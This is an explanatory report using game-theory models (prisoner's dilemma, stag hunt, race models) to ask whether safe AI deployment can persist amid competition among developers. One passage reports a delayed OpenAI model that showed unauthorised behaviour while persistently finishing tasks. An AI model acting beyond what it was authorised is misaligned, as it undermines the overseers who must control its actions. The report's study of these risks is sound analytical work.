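# Can Safe AI Deployment Become a Stable Equilibrium under Competition and Institutional Pressure?

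## What would it mean for safe AI deployment to be a stable equilibrium?

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete for customers, capital and the technical lead. Making a system safe to release takes staff, computing power and time, so a rival that spends less on safety may reach the market sooner. Companies might therefore release systems carefully only until one of them loses a lead by doing so. Some of their leaders share this worry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms backed him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this appeal and uses an economic model to examine when profit-maximising firms could slow down without a government making them.

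A *developer* is a company that trains or deploys advanced AI systems, and a *frontier developer* is one whose models are among the most capable. In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an *equilibrium* is a pattern of choices in which no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It is a *stable equilibrium* if the industry returns to it after a few firms deviate or a new firm enters. Whether safe deployment can be a stable equilibrium depends on what a careful firm earns, both when its rivals are careful and when they are not.

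### What safe deployment covers

Deployment means putting a system to use, either with paying customers or inside the company that built it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes careful deployment as testing a system's safety and security during development, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short. Safe deployment also includes safeguards that remain in place after release, such as refusing dangerous requests, and monitoring to catch misuse that the safeguards miss.

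In September 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Checking a model only at launch can also be too late. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a public post in which OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability, and that it had slowed down for a time to meet its own standards. The slowdown included a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release.

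Outsiders have trouble seeing most of this work. Askell and colleagues compare a buyer of AI to an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the aviation software. Regulators face the same difficulty and may be too strict or too lax as a result. Even the developer may misjudge its own system, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, the system card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) mentioned no safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run the tests without publishing the results, and that outsiders could not find out. Willingness to delay is even harder to observe, because it shows only when a model fails a test and the firm has something to lose by waiting.

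Askell and colleagues acknowledge that safety work comes in degrees but treat it as all-or-nothing to simplify their analysis. Doing the same here makes the basic game easy to follow.

### Two firms and no penalty for speed

Suppose two developers each choose between Safe, which means doing the safety work, and Fast, which means cutting it to release sooner. Each developer's *payoff* is what it expects to earn, in arbitrary units. The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters.

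| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm plays Safe** | 4 | 0 |
| **Firm plays Fast** | 5 | 2 |

Two Safe firms share a healthy market and earn 4 each. If a Fast firm faces a Safe one, the Fast firm takes most of the business and earns 5, while the Safe firm earns 0. Two Fast firms also end up even, but they have worse products and more trouble, so they earn only 2 each.

If its rival chooses Safe, a firm earns 5 by choosing Fast and 4 by choosing Safe. If its rival chooses Fast, it earns 2 by choosing Fast and 0 by choosing Safe. Each firm therefore earns more by choosing Fast whatever its rival does, so both choose Fast and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if both chose Safe. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is any game in which the temptation to defect alone ($T =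 5$) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation ($R = 4$), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection ($P = 2$), which exceeds the payoff of the lone cooperator ($S = 0$).

Both firms playing Fast is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice. To choose Fast, a firm only has to know its own payoffs, and it doesn't have to distrust the other firm. A promise to play Safe does not help, because a firm that believes the promise still earns more by playing Fast.

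One could object that real firms care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues call a purely profit-driven company implausible and use it as a kind of worst case, warning that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them so. A firm whose leaders and staff mind causing harm has a lower payoff from Fast than the table shows. How much lower is uncertain, because companies that sincerely mean to put safety first may still face shareholders who press them to cut corners, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes.

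### What a penalty for speed changes

Let every Fast firm expect to lose an amount $k$ through fines, customers who leave and accidents. (A one-in-ten chance of losing 15 makes $k$ equal to 1.5.) Subtract $k$ from both Fast payoffs, and suppose that a firm competes with many rivals, a share $x$ of which play Safe. Its average payoffs are then

$$\text{Safe: } 4x + 0(1-x) = 4x$$

$$\text{Fast: } 5x + 2(1-x) - k = 2 + 3x - k$$

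Acting safely has a higher payoff than cutting corners when $4x > 2 + 3x - k$, which simplifies to $x > 2 - k$. We call $2 - k$ the *tipping share*, since acting safely has the higher payoff once the share of firms doing so exceeds it.

| $k$ | Fast against Safe | Fast against Fast | Tipping share | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | none (above 100%) | all Fast |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 50% | all Safe, all Fast |
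| 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 20% | all Safe, all Fast |
| 2.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | none (below 0%) | all Safe |

Below $k = 1$ the tipping share is above 100%, so even a firm whose rivals are all Safe does better by going Fast, and the penalty hurts firms without changing their choices. Above $k = 2$ Safe is the better choice against any mix of rivals. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. A firm does better by being Safe if more than half its rivals are Safe when $k = 1.5$, or more than a fifth when $k = 1.8$. An industry exactly at the tipping share is in balance, but one firm switching in either direction tips it.

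Game theorists call the middle case a *stag hunt*. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer if each keeps to his post, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. A hunter who expects the hunt to succeed will stay, because a share of the deer is better than a hare, but he may leave if he doubts that the others will stay. Similarly, a developer in the middle range may cut corners because it fears that its rivals will, rather than because it wants to get ahead of them.

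The tipping share can also be read as how confident a firm must be that its rival will cooperate. In Askell and colleagues' model, a firm assigns a probability to its rival's cooperating and cooperates if doing so has the higher expected value. With the payoffs above, that probability must exceed $2 - k$, so a 60% chance that a single rival will be Safe is enough at $k = 1.5$ but not at $k = 1.2$. Fines and legal liability lower the required probability by making Fast less profitable. Askell and colleagues suspect that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not raced each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of a failure. However, the penalty a firm fears depends on what others can detect, which may be little for AI systems.

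### Having a safe equilibrium, reaching it and keeping it

People who argue over whether the market can deliver safe AI often conflate three questions: whether a safe equilibrium exists, whether the industry can reach it from its current position, and whether it would survive shocks and new entrants once established. These questions can have different answers even under the same payoffs.

In the example, a stable safe equilibrium exists whenever $k$ is above 1, but developers may not reach it. In a later Tanner Lecture, Skyrms considers large populations whose members meet in random pairs and shift toward strategies with higher payoffs. Defection takes over in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt either outcome may win, depending on the initial mix. Suppose ten developers are all Fast and $k = 1.8$. The first to switch to Safe earns 0 instead of 0.2. A second would find one Safe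 firm among its nine rivals (11%), still below the tipping share. A third would find two (22%) and would gain by switching. Two firms therefore have to switch at a loss before any other gains by following. At $k = 1.5$, five of the ten have to, and each might reasonably wait for the others.

One rule of thumb for a firm that has no idea how its rival will act is to treat Safe and Fast as equally likely. The firm then expects 2 from choosing Safe and $3.5 - k$ from choosing Fast, so Safe is the better choice when $k$ exceeds 1.5, and the two tie at $k = 1.5$. The equilibrium in which both firms make the choice with the higher expected payoff under this rule is called *risk-dominant*. At $k = 1.8$ the risk-dominant equilibrium is Safe (2 against 1.7). At $k = 1.2$ it is Fast (2.3 against 2), so uncertain firms can sensibly choose Fast even though both would be better off in the safe equilibrium.

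The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rational players should have no difficulty cooperating in a stag hunt if one acts first and the other sees it. With $k = 1.5$, if one developer visibly commits to Safe, its rival gets 4 for following and 3.5 for going Fast. The rival therefore follows, and the leader can predict this. At $k = 0.5$, the same commitment achieves nothing, because the rival gets 4.5 for going Fast and only 4 for following. Since outsiders can see so little of what developers do on safety, leading by example may be harder in practice than in this model.

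A Nash equilibrium alone gives weak assurance that safe deployment will last. At exactly $k = 1$, a firm that switches to Fast in an all-Safe industry still earns 4, so all-Safe counts as an equilibrium. But the firm has no incentive to switch back either, and once there are a few Fast firms, they earn 1 against each other while Safe firms earn 0 against them, so Fast can spread.

Biologists devised a stricter test for this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy as *evolutionarily stable* if it earns more against itself than any alternative earns against it or, where those two tie, if it earns more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Safe fails this test at $k = 1$ and passes at any higher $k$. Equivalently, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it has an *invasion barrier*, a share of deviants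 below which it still earns more than they do. For Safe the barrier is $k - 1$, so an all-Safe industry can absorb defections by up to half its firms at $k = 1.5$ and up to four-fifths at $k = 1.8$. At $k = 1.05$ it can absorb only 5%, which is less than one firm in an industry of ten.

Shocks also recur. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population whose members move towards whatever has been earning more but occasionally switch at random. In two-player, two-choice symmetric games with two strict equilibria (ones where moving alone makes a player worse off), the paper finds that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run, because it takes more chance switches to leave. In the ten-firm industry at $k = 1.8$, two chance switches away from all-Fast are enough to make Safe earn more, while eight away from all-Safe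 are needed to make Fast earn more. At $k = 1.2$, leaving all-Fast takes eight switches and leaving all-Safe takes two.

It is unclear how far to trust this prediction for AI. It can fail if random switches are more common in one state than in the other, and firms may well slip from Safe into Fast more easily than from Fast into Safe. The prediction is also about the long run, which could be very long for an industry with few firms and a technology that changes by the month.

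Some shocks change $k$ itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2023 US order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, an oversight that ended when the administration changed. If losing a rule lowered $k$ from 1.8 to 0.9, the safe equilibrium would no longer exist, so no invasion barrier could protect it.

Finally, newcomers can bring a strategy that the incumbents had not considered. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses a repeated two-player race in which Unsafe play brings faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but adds to the chance that a winner loses everything. That chance corresponds to $k$ in the example. If each player must always play Safe or always play Unsafe, the example's three regions reappear. Mutual Unsafe play is the only equilibrium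 when the risk from constant Unsafe play is below about 52%, both outcomes are equilibria between 52% and 92%, and mutual Safe play is the only equilibrium above 92%.

Once strategies that copy the opponent's last move are added, Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the risk levels examined (10%, 60% and 90%). An entrant that plays Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of an Always Safe opponent and wins the prize with almost no risk. At 90% risk, the surviving strategy starts Safe and answers Unsafe with Unsafe. A claim that safe deployment is stable therefore holds only for the deviations considered, and the two-choice table includes very few.

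### Three norms an industry could settle into

That table omits one deviation, which is to do only part of the safety work. Firms under a *safety-first norm* do the safety work they believe the risk requires, whether or not anyone checks it. Under a *compliance-only norm*, they do only the safety work that is checked under rules or by outside observers. Under a *speed-first norm*, they cut safety work whenever it delays development or release.

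The three kinds of developer act differently when a model has passed every required test but the engineers still have doubts about it. A safety-first developer holds the model back. A compliance-only developer releases it with the required documentation. A speed-first developer may already have released it, without running the tests it thought it could skip without penalty.

An all-Fast industry follows the speed-first norm, but an all-Safe industry is more ambiguous. Fines and lost customers punish only detected shortcuts, so a firm that does only what is checked can look Safe from outside while avoiding much of $k$ and keeping some of its speed. An industry can settle quite firmly into this behavior, and how well the public is then protected depends on how much of the danger the checks cover.

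### Why a stable outcome can be a bad one

A stable outcome is one that firms will stick with, but it need not make anyone better off. The all-Fast outcome at $k = 1.5$ is stable, yet each firm gets 0.5 when it could have got 4. In that case the firms themselves would want a different outcome, but other harms give them no reason to want one.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people other than the firm that causes it and the firm's customers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Their AI example is biased software for pre-trial risk assessment, which is more likely to hurt the accused than the institutions that buy it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. Others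 could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay, so even a firm that expects a lawsuit has reason to count only part of the damage.

Suppose that $k$ is 0.5 and that each Fast firm also does 3 units of damage to outsiders. Two Fast firms earn 1.5 each while outsiders lose 6, for a total of −3, whereas two Safe firms would produce a total of 8. Neither firm's payoff includes the outsiders' losses, so Fast remains the only equilibrium. Courts could change this without making firms pay for all the harm. If each Fast firm had to pay for 1.6 of the 3 units, $k$ would rise to 2.1 and Safe would be the better choice whatever the other firm did.

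Firms may also be content when all of them deploy unsafely. In a single round of Fernández Domingos and Han's race, before accounting for the risk of a setback, two players earn 2 each if both choose Unsafe and 1 each if both choose Safe, so both would lose by switching to Safe together. If the damage fell entirely on bystanders, the industry would have no reason of its own to cooperate on safety, and any pressure to change would have to come from outside.

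Cooperation among firms does not necessarily benefit the public. As Askell and colleagues observe, a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but customers mostly benefit. Antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end such competition. An agreement to delay releases could likewise keep useful products off the market or protect incumbents from competition. A safety-first norm also depends on what precautions firms believe the risk requires. If they all underestimate the risk, each can do everything it thinks necessary, see no reason to change, and still release systems that are too dangerous.

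## Why might competing developers trade safety for speed?

The Safe/Fast example assumed that a firm can gain by cutting safety work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a firm gains by avoiding delay, since a developer that does extra testing can lose market share. Several economists and AI researchers have modelled how much safety a firm would give up to avoid that loss. In their models, the amount depends on how close the firm's rivals are, how many there are, and how much worse losing the race is than winning it.

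### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability $c$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

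A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its *enmity* towards the rival. Enmity ranges from $e = 0$, where the team does not care who wins, to $e = 1$, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only with a safety level below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is therefore worth just under $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth $s(1 - e)$, since the leader succeeds with probability $s$. The runner-up stays behind as long as

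$$s(1 - e) \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race. It therefore chooses a safety level of $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is the enmity between developers, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the highest level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader in the first case raised its safety level to 0.5, the runner-up's payoff would be 0.25 for staying behind and almost 0.3 for overtaking. The runner-up would therefore overtake, with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would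 rise from 60% to about 70%.

The formula does not include the leader's absolute capability, so a team could become far more capable and still be no safer if the runner-up kept pace.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team may know its staff and budget but not its own capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is.

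If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$, a team that knows nothing about them can reduce its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and become $\varepsilon/\mu$ more likely to win. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth $se$ to it. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the added risk balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, or at full safety if that exceeds 1. The paper's formulas for all three situations give the following chances of disaster when $\mu = 1$.

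| Enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every case compared. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the leader's average lead shrinks from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five. Knowing about capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed that an uninformed team lacks. Whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are to each other.

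Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At $\mu = 5$ and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. This helps little in practice, because the danger is already small under these conditions.

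### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, luck determines capability and money is not a factor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI.

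In this model, even if no new money enters the industry, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, says that each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as competitors enter.

The model also predicts that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could be why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

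Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, more resources can make AGI safer because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capabilities, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. One plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to protect that gain, while a firm that races only because others do has more reason to spend on speed. If the result is right, limiting computing power could increase the danger when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

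It is unclear how much weight the finding about the number of competitors should carry, because *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier found the opposite. In its model, players push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The two models, which have an author in common, therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a third or fourth developer makes things worse.

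A model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests how a crowded industry could be more dangerous even if each firm were more careful. Labs in the model choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research, and new entrants don't reduce the computing power of existing labs. In the main version, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five, because each lab races harder. In another version, every added lab also brings its own danger. Each lab may then do less capability research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

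The models also differ on what happens when one firm slows down alone. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, according to UChicago Harris, competitors slow down too if a firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals match a small slowdown only if the prize for commercial leadership is large compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times as large, and rivals speed up if it is smaller than that.

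### Why shared ruin may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe need not make players more careful, because the catastrophe would be equally bad for a player who waited. Tan's players are the United States and China, but the payoffs would look the same for two firms.

The player that deploys AGI first pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. With probability $1 - \pi$ it causes a catastrophe that costs each player $D$. The expected payoffs are

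$$\text{Leader: } (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower: } S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The term $(1-\pi)D$ appears in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better than following whenever $(1 - 2S)\pi V > I$, however large $D$ is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, leading costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 2,000, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The leader expects $90 - 200 - 10 = -120$ and the follower expects $-200$, so each player would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If the catastrophe cost 20,000 instead, the payoffs would be $-1{,}920$ and $-2{,}000$, and leading would still be better by 80. When the catastrophe costs 2,000, players would rush to deploy for any prize above about 11, but deployment is worth its risk only for a prize above about 233. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*.

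For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would stop the race. It might convince both players that $D$ is larger than they had thought, but $D$ has no effect on the choice. A warning shot could even speed them up if each trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose a player believes that its own system would be safe with probability 90% and its rival's with probability 80%. Following now means an expected loss of 400, so leading is better by 280 instead of 80. Tan calls the extra 200 a "saviour premium". It grows with $D$, so the player most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest incentive to lead.

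Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. One makes the leader bear an additional loss of its own if its system causes a catastrophe. In the example, a private loss above 800 would make following a better choice than leading. Suing a company after a global catastrophe would be of little use, so the company would have to put the money at stake beforehand, for instance as collateral.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

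The cancellation depends on what Tan assumes the follower faces. Tan compares deploying first with watching a rival deploy at the same moment and at the same risk, but both firms could also wait. Assigning that outcome a payoff of 0 for each firm is cautious, since waiting may also make a later system safer. If its rival would wait, a firm then gets 0 by waiting and $-120$ by deploying, and $D$ is the reason it should wait too.

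The table keeps the numbers from the example but varies the chance of ruin. If both firms race, they are equally likely to be first.

| Chance of ruin | Firm deploys, rival waits | Both race | Firm waits, rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 24.5 | −20 | both firms prefer racing |
| 3% | 27 | −16.5 | −60 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | −120 | −160 | −200 | stag hunt |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt above about 4%, where a firm does better to wait if its rival waits. Below about 2%, the firms face no dilemma because each would prefer a race to a mutual pause, even if the public would not.

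In 2026, critics of the prisoner's dilemma comparison argued that people who believe advanced AI could be catastrophic cannot also assume that a firm would want to build it whatever its rivals did. If building costs little and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a lone developer expects to lose when a catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as winning is good. At a 5% chance, the threshold is nineteen times. Tan reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 20%, and that the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. These estimates are for AI in general, so the chance for any one release could be much lower.

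In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same division in a model of two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop. If the risk is low relative to the profits from further development, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. Fudenberg and Koh cite the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. These are the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, though an executive risks little by expressing them when nobody is offering a pause.

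Rivalry between states pushes the payoffs back towards a prisoner's dilemma, because a government may value being ahead for its own sake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this by subtracting a rival's capability from a country's own security, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Let $A$ be the payoff from reaching AGI first, $B$ the payoff from coming second, $x$ the chance that a country wins if it alone holds back, and $c$ the shared cost of acceleration. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if $(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$. If $c$ is larger, restraint by both countries is an equilibrium, but so is acceleration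 by both.

The best reply to the critics is that firms in a stag hunt will still race if they distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. An endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely only when trust is high. So firms with little trust in each other end up with the same outcome as in a prisoner's dilemma.

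How confident a firm must be that its rival will wait also depends on how safe it thinks it is compared with that rival. At a 10% chance of ruin, a firm in the table's game should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to wait. If it believes, as in the saviour example, that the rival's system would be twice as likely to cause ruin as its own, that threshold rises to about 54%. Two developers that each consider themselves the more responsible one could therefore race where firms without that belief would both have waited.

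Firms may also disagree about the danger. A developer that puts the chance of ruin at 3% faces a prisoner's dilemma and does better by racing whatever its rival does, even if that rival puts the chance at 10% and would rather wait. Similarly, in Polborn's earlier model, the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level of dangerous activity is an equilibrium. An agreement among the worried developers would therefore have to change the least worried developer's incentives or hold without its participation.

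The critics seem right that firms need not race if they take catastrophic risk as seriously as some of their leaders say they do. But the critics have shown only that a pause could hold once every firm expected the others to keep to it.

### Testing the assumptions

Tan assumes a winner-takes-all race, in which coming second is worth almost nothing. Giving the follower a share of the prize weakens the incentive to go first, but in the example above, leading would still be better by 35 if the follower got a quarter of the market. The follower's share would have to reach about 44% before a firm was content to follow. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits from AGI after the fact, as one way to provide this share.

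Gan varies how much an early arrival matters. In his baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. This is far from winner-takes-all, since customers can switch to a later model, but the chance of catastrophe is still 75%. If arriving early mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If it had no effect on who won the prize, the chance would be 12%, close to the 6% that the labs would choose under a common rule.

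Competition for the lead appears to explain most of the danger, but how much it explains depends on the method. Gan calculates that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If labs must first count all the danger their own research creates, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The calculation shows how a race of that speed could arise, but does not establish that real labs are in one.

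**Safety slows a firm down** in all these models, and the incentive to cut precautions depends on how much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, $\mu$ measures how much capability counts relative to cutting corners. Five teams with enmity 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, including their own, would all choose full safety if dropping every precaution gained them no more than a fifth of the range between the weakest and the strongest possible team. The paper therefore suggests steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

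Cutting safety work could even slow a firm down. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that hasty development might cause small accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. A model that acts without authorisation may also be hard to sell, as OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. A firm in a hurry therefore has its own reasons to do safety work that also makes the product usable. The trade-off between safety and speed is sharper for precautions against rare or distant harms that customers would not notice.

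Better safety research may reduce risk less than hoped, because firms may respond by developing AI faster. In Gan's model, if safety research taught labs 25% more each month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the labs sped up in response. Delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, slower development just prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down.

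In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which makes mutual restraint possible. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that assumes its rival's technology will stay at its current level keeps developing as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. For example, it would continue if another month of development raised all future profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of ending them, but would stop if the risk were 4%. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, no equilibrium takes the technology beyond the point where the gain equals the risk, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can adjust their speed at every moment, racing and restraint are both equilibria at intermediate levels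 of danger, and racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety research advances.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about capabilities made teams more reckless, but when firms can respond to each other, knowing whether a rival has stopped can have the opposite effect. If firms learn this too slowly, one that stops gets nothing in return, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make firms less willing to stop, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than go first. In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the labs would slow to the pace of a common rule. Real publication is partial and late, though, and foreign rivals can read it too.

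## Does safe or unsafe development spread when firms copy what succeeds?

The firms in the models above know what each choice is worth to them and to their rivals, and they pick the one that is best for them. Real developers often lack that information and may copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory, which began in 1973 as a mathematical account of contests between animals, studies how successful strategies spread through a population.

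### Imitation in place of calculation

Successful strategies spread among firms through imitation, much as they spread in biology by leaving more offspring. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes that a strategy's payoff depends on how common each strategy already is, as in the tipping-share example.

The usual rule for imitation compares two firms at a time. Firm A, with average payoff $f_A$, looks at a randomly chosen firm B, with average payoff $f_B$, and adopts B's strategy with probability

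$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}$$

$\beta$ measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At $\beta = 0$, firm A has a 50% chance of copying another firm, whatever either one earns. At $\beta = 0.1$, it has a 73% chance of copying a firm that earns 10 more than it does and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 less, so less profitable practices sometimes spread. Occasionally a firm also tries a strategy that no other firm is using.

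Because of these mistakes and experiments, the population never settles for good. Researchers instead calculate the share of time it spends in each state over the long run, called the *stationary distribution*. If experiments are rare, each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so firms nearly always all use the same strategy. Suppose that a lone Safe firm takes over an all-Unsafe industry once in 100 attempts, and a lone Unsafe firm takes over an all-Safe industry once in 25. If both experiments are equally common, the industry will be all-Safe a fifth of the time and all-Unsafe the rest. Like Kandori and colleagues' prediction, these shares hold only in the long run.

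### A race with three strategies

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. A race takes $W$ development steps, and the first to finish wins a prize $B$, which the two split if they tie. In every round, the firms share a market income $b$ in proportion to their speed. A Safe firm pays a cost $c$ each round and advances one step. An Unsafe firm pays nothing and advances $s > 1$ steps, so it needs only $W/s$ rounds.

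In each round, outsiders may discover an Unsafe firm's shortcuts, in which case the firm loses its market income for that round. A firm that never takes precautions also has a probability $p$ of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. A firm that skips precautions half the time runs half that risk.

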